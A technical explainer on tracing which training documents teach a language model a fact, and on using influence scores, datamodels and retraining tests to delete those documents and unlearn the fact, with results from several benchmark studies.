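# Using fact tracing to remove documents and unlearn knowledge in language models

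## What it means to remove a fact by removing its documents

Fact tracing means finding the training documents from which a language model learned a particular fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) named the task. Fact tracing is a branch of training-data attribution, which covers any method of estimating how training examples affected a model's output. The methods rank documents by how strongly they support a given answer, and researchers call the top-ranked documents proponents. The ranking can help explain where an answer came from. A developer who wants to remove the fact might also use the ranking to delete the proponents and train again, or to alter the finished model.

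When a user asks OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, about Seattle's Space Needle, its answer includes the fact that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The institute publishes OLMo's training data, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for exact matches to the model's output. The tool retrieved ten documents containing the model's phrase, the most it retrieves for any one phrase. Many more pages presumably give the same fact in other words, and an exact search misses them.

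If the institute deleted those ten pages and trained OLMo again, the new model would very probably still give the right year, because the other pages would remain. It is also unclear how much the ten pages contributed to the original answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret a match as a cause of the output.

### How a model acquires a fact, and how to check for it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that are set during training. A large model has billions of them. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token better. By Liu and colleagues' count, the largest OLMo model trained on 3.2 billion documents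 containing 4.6 trillion tokens, about 99 percent of them in pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, selected set, for instance to make the model follow instructions. A model can learn a fact at either stage. Experimenters often insert facts by fine-tuning because few of them can afford to repeat pretraining.

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gives "1962" a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69; at one in a hundred it is 4.6. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves all the parameters slightly against the gradient. A page about the Space Needle therefore leaves no separate record in the model, because it shifts the same parameters that every other document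 shifts. This is why Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database.

To test whether a model knows a fact, an experimenter gives it an unfinished sentence and checks how it continues. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) wrote a sentence template for each of 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They accepted any of several correct names and ignored capitalization and filler words. Guessing scores close to zero because so many continuations are possible. Their models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, completed 16.3, 28.0 and 32.4 percent of the facts correctly. Even the largest model missed about two thirds of the facts, so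 an experimenter has to confirm that a model recalls a fact before trying to remove it.

The threshold for saying that a model recalls a fact is partly a matter of choice. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model that produces a statement with 10 percent probability should count as knowing it. A right-or-wrong test can also exaggerate small changes. If the probability of "1962" falls from 36 to 34 percent while a wrong year stays at 35, the model goes from passing to failing even though it has barely changed. It therefore helps to look at the probability of the right answer alongside the accuracy.

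### From a chosen fact to a tested removal

Removing a fact starts with stating it precisely, usually as two things and a relation between them, such as (Space Needle, built for, 1962 World's Fair). The wording determines which documents count as relevant and which questions belong in the test. For example, a page that says only that the Space Needle opened in 1962 supports a related but different fact.

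Next comes the scoring of documents. The simplest method is BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and never consults the model. The main alternative is an influence score, an estimate of how an output would change if one training document were removed or given more weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea from statistics to neural networks. For a training document $z$ and a test question with its answer $q$, the score is

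$$s(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula compares the direction in which $z$ pushes the parameters with the direction that would improve the answer to $q$. The matrix corrects for how firmly the rest of the training data hold the parameters in place. With $n$ training documents, removing $z$ should raise the loss on $q$ by roughly $s/n$.

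Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they measure how the loss changes when $z$ gains weight. Without it, a positive score means that removing the document should lower the model's confidence in its answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the same interpretation. When Koh and Liang removed single images from the training set of a simple digit classifier and retrained it, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Large language models do not meet that assumption. The formula also estimates the effect of removing one document at a time, whereas removing a fact may require removing hundreds.

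A datamodel deals with many removals at once. It is a simple function that predicts a model's output from the list of documents it was trained on:

$$\hat f(S') = \beta_0 + \sum_{z_i \in S'} \beta_i \;\approx\; f_q(\mathcal{A}(S')).$$

Here $S'$ is any part of the full training set $S$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, and $f_q$ measures the resulting model's output on $q$. Each document has a fixed weight $\beta_i$, and the predicted output is the sum of the weights of the documents in $S'$. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 pictures, and fitted the weights to their outputs by regression. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training pictures chosen using these weights turned a right answer into a wrong one. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, but Chang and colleagues rule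 the method out for pretraining language models, where even a single run is expensive.

BM25 and influence scores pick out different documents. Chang and colleagues used both to rank passages from the whole pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. Some of these influential passages never mention the fact but reinforce common names or the kind of answer a relation usually takes.

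Someone then has to choose a cutoff, and the same cutoff can remove far more documents with one scoring method than with another. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), pooling the top 500 documents for each of 50 facts gave between 4,800 and 18,200 documents, depending on the scoring method, because some methods pick the same documents for many facts. A method could look better simply by deleting more, so the study removed the same number of documents for every method.

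Once the list of documents is fixed, the experimenter can delete them, train the model again and measure what the new model still recalls. This is called a remove-and-retrain test. Unlearning takes less compute because it changes the trained model to remove the effect of some data or some knowledge, without full retraining. With either method, the experimenter then tests the model on both the target fact and knowledge that nobody meant to remove. Losing that other knowledge is called collateral forgetting.

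The same 2026 study used a second model, retrained with nothing removed, as its baseline, since retraining alone can change some answers. Deleting every annotated proponent, meaning every document labelled as stating one of the 50 facts, lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 points. Deleting the documents ranked highest by the better gradient-based methods lowered it further, but also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same relations by 8 to 15 points. The loss on the 50 target facts was about three times as large, and facts of other relations were unaffected.

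### The retrained model as the standard

The documents chosen for removal form the forget set, $S_F$, and all the rest form the retain set, $S_R$. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the usual formal definition. An unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$, which takes the trained model and the forget set, is exact if for every possible forget set

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(S_R).$$

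The $d$ above the equals sign means "equal in distribution". Training starts from random numbers and usually takes documents in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore requires that both procedures could produce the same models with the same probabilities. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) states the same condition for a single deleted record, as when one person withdraws one entry.

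Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for a large model by any route short of retraining. A looser version allows a small discrepancy. For any set $O$ of possible models it requires

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S),S_F)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S_R)\in O]+\delta,$$

and the same with the two procedures exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, this is the exact definition again. Evaluators cannot compare distributions over billions of parameters directly, so they compare outputs with those of a retrained reference model: one trained in the same way without the forget set. A good datamodel can estimate those outputs without the retraining, and Georgiev and colleagues build an unlearning method on that.

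The definition doesn't require the model to get the removed material wrong. If the retrained reference model still dates the Space Needle correctly, the unlearned model should too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if the documents in a forget set made no difference to the model's answers, about those documents or anything else, the correct response to a deletion request is to leave the model as it is.

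### Removing documents, removing knowledge, suppressing output

Triantafillou and colleagues therefore propose two terms for what the literature calls unlearning. "Untraining" means reversing the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set, while "unlearning" means removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. If $S_{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept, and the forget set is a sample from it, the standard for unlearning is a model trained on $S \setminus S_{\text{full}}$, the training data with all examples of the concept removed.

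Their example is a model that has learned to classify shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the remaining training data contains many other circles but few other stars. A model retrained without the three shapes still classifies the two circles correctly but now gets the star wrong. Untraining has fully succeeded, even though the model can still recognise circles. A widely reported fact is like the circles. If a thousand pages date the Space Needle to 1962 and a developer retrains without ten of them, the influence of those ten is gone, as the definition requires, but the model will most likely still answer "1962". A fact that appears on only one obscure page is more like the star, so retraining without that page is more likely to remove the model's knowledge of it.

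The two goals coincide when the forget set is the full set, and fact tracing is an attempt to find $S_{\text{full}}$ for one fact. This set is better defined for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to concepts for which it makes sense to leave out some subset of the training data, and exclude general abilities that arise from many kinds of example. Single facts seem to fit this definition, although the boundaries of their sets can also be unclear. Akyürek and colleagues note that a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. Whether that sentence belongs in the set depends on whether the aim is to remove only statements of the fact or everything that implies it.

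Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also object to the loose use of "unlearning", but they would assign the word the other way round, reserving it for deletion of a precisely specified data set, with retraining as the standard. They propose other names, such as editing or suppression, for everything else. They worry that if knowledge is the target, somebody has to decide how far it extends. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The two papers disagree far more about vocabulary than about substance. A reader of any unlearning study still has to check whether its goal was to remove data or knowledge.

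Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, propose letting unlearning requests describe knowledge instead of naming documents. Regulators, business customers and product teams mostly have no access to the training data and cannot name a single document, but they can describe the knowledge they want removed. Tan and Gong accept that such a request comes with no retain set and no retrained model to measure against, so their approach lacks the clearest available definition of success.

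In their own experiment, they removed dog breeds from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using example pictures they had gathered themselves. The two methods that best balanced forgetting against preserved ability cut accuracy on the target breeds by 91 and 98 percent, but by only 35 and 27 percent on pictures from a different collection. Two cruder methods cut accuracy on that second collection by 85 and 88 percent, but did more damage to the model's other knowledge. These numbers do not carry over directly to facts in language models, but the experiment shows that a model can appear to have lost a concept when it has mostly lost the examples used to remove it.

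Stopping a model from expressing a fact is a separate aim. A developer can train the model to refuse questions about the Space Needle, or filter the date out of its output. Bogen and colleagues call this output suppression and argue that it is no substitute for removal, since the information may remain in the parameters and affect other answers. Yoon and colleagues list ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material, including paraphrased questions, questions in other languages and a little further fine-tuning. They also note that a blanket refusal gets a perfect score on any test that checks only whether answers are missing, although a retrained reference model would often give a partly correct answer.

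### Who asks for removal, and what would satisfy them

Privacy requests come closest to the formal definition. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models, though Bogen and colleagues say lawyers have not settled the point. If someone complains that a company used their data without consent, retraining the model without those data resolves the complaint, even if the model can still guess things about the person from other people's records. Retraining is not enough for someone who fears exposure, because the model could still produce a deleted phone number or infer an illness. That person would judge success by the model's outputs. Suppressing information can sometimes be enough in law. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google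 to hide certain results from searchers in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the stored data.

At least in the United States, copyright protects a work's expression but not its facts or ideas. A newspaper whose articles are removed from the training data therefore cannot object if the model can still state when the Space Needle was built, though it can object if the model reproduces its paragraphs. Removing the works does not guarantee that the model will stop reproducing protected expression, and Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey, which it learned from people's own photographs. The test for the copyright holder is whether outputs are substantially similar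 to the protected work, and comparing the model with a retrained reference model cannot settle that.

The goal of a safety request is to remove knowledge, whichever documents it came from. A developer who wants a model without hazardous knowledge gains little from deleting half of the relevant pages. Success would mean that the model cannot supply the knowledge however a question is worded, or after modest further training. The usual evidence is much weaker. It is a lower score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Yoon and colleagues classify this score as a measure of suppressed capability because there is no retrained model to compare with. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can combine harmless documents into something hazardous, and that a user can supply missing information in the prompt. They doubt that anyone can draw a reasonable boundary around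 the documents to remove. Instead of choosing documents one by one, some developers use topic filtering, which removes all training text that a word list or classifier assigns to an unwanted subject.

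## Why repeated statements of a fact are hard to trace and remove

Choosing documents one by one works badly when many of them state the same fact. Consider an invented example in which each document stating the fact has a 30 percent chance of teaching it to the model, independently of the others. After training on $N$ such documents, the model recalls the fact with probability

$$r(N) = 1 - 0.7^N.$$

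If each document stating a fact independently gave a model a 0.30 chance of recalling it, five documents would give a 0.83 chance and twenty would give a 0.999 chance. These numbers are illustrative, since real documents differ in how much they contribute to recall and do not act independently.

Suppose a developer scores each of the twenty documents by how much recall would fall without it. Each document scores about 0.0003, and the scores add up to 0.007. A developer who relied on that sum would expect recall to stay above 0.99 after deleting all twenty, but it would fall from 0.999 to 0. If only one of the documents existed, the same text would score 0.30, nearly 900 times as high.

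If the developer finds only 10 of the 20 documents and retrains without them, recall falls by less than three points, and the developer might wrongly conclude that those ten had little to do with the fact. Recall is still 0.83 after 15 are removed, and most of the drop comes when the last few are removed.

Considering many removals together helps somewhat. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the data would give each of the twenty documents a weight of about 0.014, for a total of 0.27. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages a document's effect over every order in which the documents could arrive. It would give each document 0.05, and these shares do add up to 0.999. However, computing it exactly takes $2^n$ training runs for $n$ documents (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *Bergson*). Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of removing each document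 alone and assume that the effects roughly add up.

### Why the single scores add up to too little

Koh and Liang derive their influence score for an infinitesimally small change in one document's weight, so using it to predict the effect of deleting the document is an extrapolation. Researchers usually estimate the effect of deleting a group by adding its members' scores, which assumes that each document's effect is the same whether or not the others are deleted.

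Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this practice on logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes little compute to retrain. For each of five data sets, they formed 1,700 groups, mostly of similar examples, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data. The summed scores usually had the right sign but were too small, except for groups whose removal improved the model's predictions.

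The influence formula uses the matrix $H$ computed with every document still present, which helps explain the shortfall. The twenty statements of a fact may supply much of the curvature that keeps the parameters near their current values, so removing them can let the parameters move further than the formula predicts. In a model with a single parameter, if the group supplies a share $c$ of the total curvature, a better estimate is the summed score multiplied by $1/(1-c)$. This is twice the sum when $c$ is one half, and ten times the sum when $c$ is nine tenths. This estimate, called a one-step Newton approximation, came close to the true effects in the experiments of Koh and colleagues, but it requires a new matrix for every group.

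The summed scores still put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. If this held for language models, a developer could at least tell which groups of documents matter most. But the same paper constructs cases where the relationship does not hold. In a later paper, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose groups of very similar examples. Across six combinations of data set and small model, the rank correlation for summed scores ranged from strong to nearly zero.

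Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of documents in the group. For a group $G$ and a question $q$, the predicted rise in loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in G}s(z,q)\;+\;\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{z\in G}\sum_{z'\in G}u_z^{\top}H_q\,u_{z'},\qquad u_z=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The first part is the usual sum. In the second part, $u_z$ is the direction in which removing $z$ shifts the parameters, and $H_q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the question. A pair's term is positive when the two documents affect the answer in similar ways. For $m$ identical documents, the first part grows in proportion to $m$ and the second in proportion to $m^2$, so the twentieth copy no longer adds the same amount to the estimate as the first.

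The pair terms raised the rank correlation in all six settings, by as much as 0.67. Those settings used classifiers and regression models small enough to retrain many times, so it is unclear how well the correction would predict the effects of deletions from a language model. Heo and colleagues also applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, but to select fine-tuning data. Selecting by ordinary summed scores produced such repetitive examples that the resulting models averaged 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 66.9 for selection with the pair terms.

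*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of the same masking in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of the 1,500 records, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 formed 100 sets of five whose answers differed by only a token or so. The researchers measured each record's self-influence, which is how much lower the loss on it was in models trained on it than in models that were not.

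The average self-influence was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates, so by this measure the models had memorised the records with near-duplicates less. But when the researchers gave the models only the questions, the generated answers matched the originals much better for these records. The average similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records. A model that had not seen one version of a near-duplicated answer had usually seen others.

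Meeus and colleagues also found that the most influential training example for a unique record had about nine times the influence of the second most influential, compared with only 1.3 times for a record with near-duplicates. When several documents have almost equal scores, deleting the top one may therefore achieve little. However, their method needs hundreds of training runs, and they tested copies with small edits, which are easier to recognise than the same fact in different words.

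### A benchmark with invented facts

In a real corpus, nobody has a complete list of the documents that state a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* avoids this problem with a benchmark of invented facts, which the model can learn only from the researchers' own documents. In one task, the model learns that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated software tests. The documents average about 250 tokens.

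The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 50 such facts, with 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50 documents per fact. The test questions used a sentence pattern and input numbers that appeared in none of these documents. A second task taught sorting rules, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all others to Cedar. Its test questions used a new word for the object, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

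Each attribution method then ranked the whole fine-tuning set for every question. For a fact with $N$ documents, the method's score is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top $N$. A random ranking would score 2 percent.

TRAK and EK-FAC were the two strongest gradient-based methods on the function task. TRAK compresses each document's gradient into a few thousand numbers by random projection and compares the result with the compressed gradient for the question. It corrects the comparison using a matrix built from all the compressed gradients in place of $H$. It then multiplies the corrected value by $1-\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the model's average probability for the document's tokens.

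EK-FAC keeps the full gradients and approximates $H$ instead. In this benchmark the gradients cover 130 million parameters, so the full $H$ would have about 17 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC ignores the entries that link different layers, builds each layer's part of $H$ from two much smaller matrices, and then adjusts that part's scale in each direction.

The results for the function task are below. The corrected version of EK-FAC in the last row uses two scoring changes that the study proposes.

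| Share of a fact's documents found, by number of documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per document | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per document | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC with both corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

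TRAK's collapse is partly due to compression. With about 30 times as many numbers per document, it still found half of the documents at the highest level of repetition. But finding half is far from enough to remove a fact. At 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC missed 27 or 28 on average, and in the invented example at the start of this section, 27 remaining statements would keep recall above 0.999.

Part of the decline from left to right in the table could also come from training on each document fewer times. The researchers kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so a model with one document per fact trained on each document 200 times, while a model with 50 per fact trained on each only four times. The number of facts mattered too, at least for EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its share dropped from 0.67 to 0.22 when the researchers doubled the number of facts to 100.

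In another version of the function task, every document had a matching distractor, a one-line text in exactly the same form as the test questions and with the same answer, but about a different function. TRAK then found almost none of the right documents at any level of repetition, and EK-FAC found at most 18 percent of them.

Much of this is explained by the distractors being short, because the standard score averages over a document's tokens. A distractor has about 12 tokens, most of them similar to the question, while a real document has only a few relevant tokens among hundreds of others. TRAK's factor $1-\bar p$ added to the problem because the model had nearly memorised the real documents, so their factor was below 0.01, while the distractors had factors of 0.17 to 0.20.

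BM25 performed well even with distractors because each question contains the function's unique name, which appears in every document about that function and in none of the distractors. Its share never fell below 0.89. It also found every document in the sorting task, where questions and documents share unusual property words. Documents that state real facts can share few words with the question. For example, a page can say that the Space Needle opened for the Century 21 Exposition, another name for the 1962 World's Fair. The study lists BM25's success as a limitation of the benchmark.

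### Two corrections to gradient scores

The last row of the table shows that the gradients did contain the information needed to find the documents. One of the two corrections concerns the loss. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $-\nabla p/p$. The study replaces this with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient is $-\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length:

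$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The usual gradient for a token equals the negative log-odds gradient multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. When $p$ is 99 percent, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as long. A model that has learned a fact tends to give high probability to the tokens that state it, so those tokens barely affect the usual score. Tokens that are hard to predict, such as an arbitrary choice of example, contribute far more. Negative log-odds scoring removes the factor $1-p$, which restores the weight of the high-probability tokens. This changes how the method scores documents but not how the model is trained.

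In one example from the sorting task, scoring with the usual loss ranked a document that taught the right rule 1,499th out of 1,500, and the document's highest-scoring tokens were names of objects. Scoring with negative log-odds ranked it 12th and gave most of the weight to the words naming the correct queue.

The study's other correction is to score each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. This is possible because a document's gradient is the sum of contributions from its tokens, so each token can have its own score. Averaging only the top ten prevents hundreds of irrelevant tokens from diluting the few that matter, and it removes the advantage of short documents.

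The hardest case, with distractors and 50 documents per fact, required both changes. For a simple method that multiplies the two gradients without any matrix correction, the share found in one model was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all the tasks, using both raised the average share by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

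Repetition still caused trouble on the sorting task, where the answer depended on applying a rule. With both corrections, EK-FAC found 87 percent of the documents when each rule had five, but only 41 percent when each had fifty. The corrections also did not fix the standard form of TRAK, which mixes all tokens together when it compresses and so has no token scores to select from. In the study's remove-and-retrain test on real facts, the new loss helped all three gradient-based methods, but keeping only the top tokens made little difference.

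These are fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuning damaged the general ability of the three that the researchers checked. Those three answered between 20 and 34 percent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 49.5 percent for the original model. Each method was also given the number of documents to look for, whereas a developer searching a pretraining corpus does not know whether a fact has 20 sources or 2,000.

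### Influential passages and passages that state the fact

A method scores well on the benchmark if it finds the documents that state a fact, but in pretraining these are often not the documents that most affect the model's answer. Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar, a gradient-based method they used to search all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of their largest model's pretraining corpus. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, scales all the gradients to the same magnitude so that long passages do not dominate, and gives less weight to features the test questions share, such as their sentence pattern.

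TrackStar's top ten passages included at least one that states the fact for 52 percent of the facts, compared with 85 percent for BM25. One test question was where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, and the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have partly guessed the city from the name. If so, it might still give the same answer even if every page about Shumye were deleted.

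Chang and colleagues used a test they call tail-patch to compare how much the passages affect the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts. Passages from TrackStar raised the probability by 2.11 percentage points, and passages from BM25 raised it by 0.83 points.

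A second comparison covered only 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, some of which are labelled with the facts they state. The labelled sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points, BM25's by 0.41 and TrackStar's by 0.90. Sentences that state the fact thus had less effect than the sentences TrackStar selected, many of which do not state it. The two sets of sentences become more alike as models grow and train for longer, but they still differed clearly for the largest model.

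The test avoids repeating pretraining and is a reasonable way to compare retrieval methods, but it does not measure the effect of deleting a passage. The model has already trained on the passage, so the test measures what training on it once more adds, which can be very different from what the model would lack if it had never seen the passage. In the invented example, a twenty-first statement of the fact raises recall by only 0.0002, although all of the model's recall comes from the first twenty.

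The result also depends on how sure the model already is of the fact. TrackStar's passages added 1.42 points for facts that the model got wrong and 0.69 for facts that it got right. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training could therefore do badly in a tail-patch test, with little left for the model to learn from it. Chang and colleagues suspect that a similar saturation affects TrackStar's own scores. Fewer of its top passages state the fact when the corpus has more than 10,000 mentions of the two things the fact connects, and these very common facts have the most copies to delete.

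### Checking scores against retrained models

The linear datamodeling score is a more direct check because it compares attribution scores with the behaviour of retrained models. The evaluator trains many models on random subsets of the data, then predicts how well each model will do on a test question by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results across all the models, averaged over the test questions. A value of 1 means the predictions put the models in exactly the right order for every question.

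Quirke and colleagues calculated this score for four methods in Bergson, their open-source data attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and used 50 test passages and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184.

The order reflects how much of the training run each method takes into account. MAGIC gives each training example a weight and works backwards through every step of the run to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the final loss. SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model. TrackStar also compresses the gradients, which Quirke and colleagues consider consistent with its lower score.

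MAGIC has to save intermediate states of the model and pass back through the whole training run, so it can only be applied to later fine-tuning when someone else has pretrained the model. Quirke and colleagues recommend methods of this kind where precision matters most, such as filtering safety-relevant data. They tried MAGIC on a biosecurity benchmark. For a pretraining corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, they favour methods like TrackStar that can store and reuse compressed gradients.

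MAGIC's near-perfect score also does not mean that it solves the problem of repeated facts. A random subset almost never leaves out every statement of a widely repeated fact. If 400 models each train on a random half of the data, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all twenty documents in the invented example. The score therefore mostly measures performance on removals that leave plenty of copies behind. MAGIC calculates the effect of small changes in a document's weight almost exactly, but in that example even an exact calculation gives each document a value of about 0.0003, and the twenty values add up to less than 0.01.

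## Deleting traced documents and fine-tuning again

An experimenter has to delete the statements of a repeated fact to find out what a model recalls without them. The remove-and-retrain test that needs the least compute uses fine-tuning data. The experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model on documents that state facts, deletes the documents that a tracing method ranks highest for some of the facts the model learned, and then fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the remaining documents.

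The best-known benchmark for this test, FTRACE-TREX, began as a test of rankings. Akyürek and colleagues built it from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts that the earlier TREx project had labelled with the facts they state. They blanked out one of the two things that a fact connects in each sentence and trained the model to fill the blank. The test questions are template sentences such as "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", with the answer "piano". Each question has an average of 83 annotated proponents, counting a sentence again when a different part of it is blank. The benchmark focuses on "novel" facts, which the model gets wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, because it presumably learned them from the fine-tuning data.

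BM25 ranked the proponents best, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that a proponent always comes first. The best attribution result, from a combination of two methods, was 0.68. A developer might conclude that BM25 is also the best way to choose documents for deletion.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *TRAK*, the paper that introduced the attribution method of that name. TRAK scored only 0.42 on the ranking task. They then took 50 novel facts, pooled the 500 training examples that each method ranked highest for each fact, deleted the pool and fine-tuned again. Deleting TRAK's 17,914 examples lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for BM25's 18,146 examples and 12 percent for all 10,780 annotated proponents.

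### A rerun with equal removals

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with tighter controls. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a multilingual model with 300 million parameters, on all 1,560,453 examples for about five passes. Accuracy on the benchmark's 31,479 questions rose from 10.7 to 33.7 percent, yielding 8,437 novel facts. They drew 50 from those the model already answered correctly halfway through training, to exclude any it got right only because of a fluctuation at the end.

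The 50 facts have 11,522 annotated proponents, or 0.7 percent of the training set. Yu and colleagues removed at most that many examples, and also tried removing 2,000 and 5,000. To build each list, they took the next-ranked example for each fact in turn until they reached the exact number. They fine-tuned eight new models with different random seeds for each list from a gradient method, and one to three for BM25 and for the proponents.

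They also fine-tuned eight control models without deleting anything, and these answered only 86 percent of the 50 facts correctly on average. They say the 2023 test had treated the original model as 100 percent correct. Against that baseline, retraining alone would look like a 14-point drop, which is larger than the drop the 2023 test found after deleting either BM25's selection or every proponent. Only the 34 percent drop after deleting TRAK's selection is clearly larger.

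The table gives the results at the largest budget, in percentage points below the control models. Grad-Dot multiplies the two gradients without correcting for curvature. "Corrected" means the scores use the negative log-odds loss.

| Examples deleted (11,522 in each case) | Share of proponents deleted | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated proponents | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
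| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Grad-Dot, as published | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, corrected | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, corrected | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, corrected | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |

The correction helped all three gradient methods at every budget, and it helped TRAK most. Without it, TRAK's drop stayed between 8 and 10 points no matter how many examples Yu and colleagues deleted. That is far below the 34 percent in the 2023 test, and the different baseline probably explains only part of the gap. That test also averaged TRAK's scores over ten models trained on random subsets of the data, while the rerun used one model. Park and colleagues had found on other tasks that such averaging makes the scores much more accurate.

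Surprisingly, the models still answered about 77 percent of the 50 facts correctly after all 11,522 proponents, the labelled statements of those facts, were deleted (first row). Deleting 2,000 examples chosen by corrected EK-FAC lowered accuracy by 18 points, twice as much as deleting all the proponents. No list came close to removing the facts altogether. The most effective variant, corrected EK-FAC scored on only the top ten tokens of each example, lowered accuracy by 46 points, to about 40 percent.

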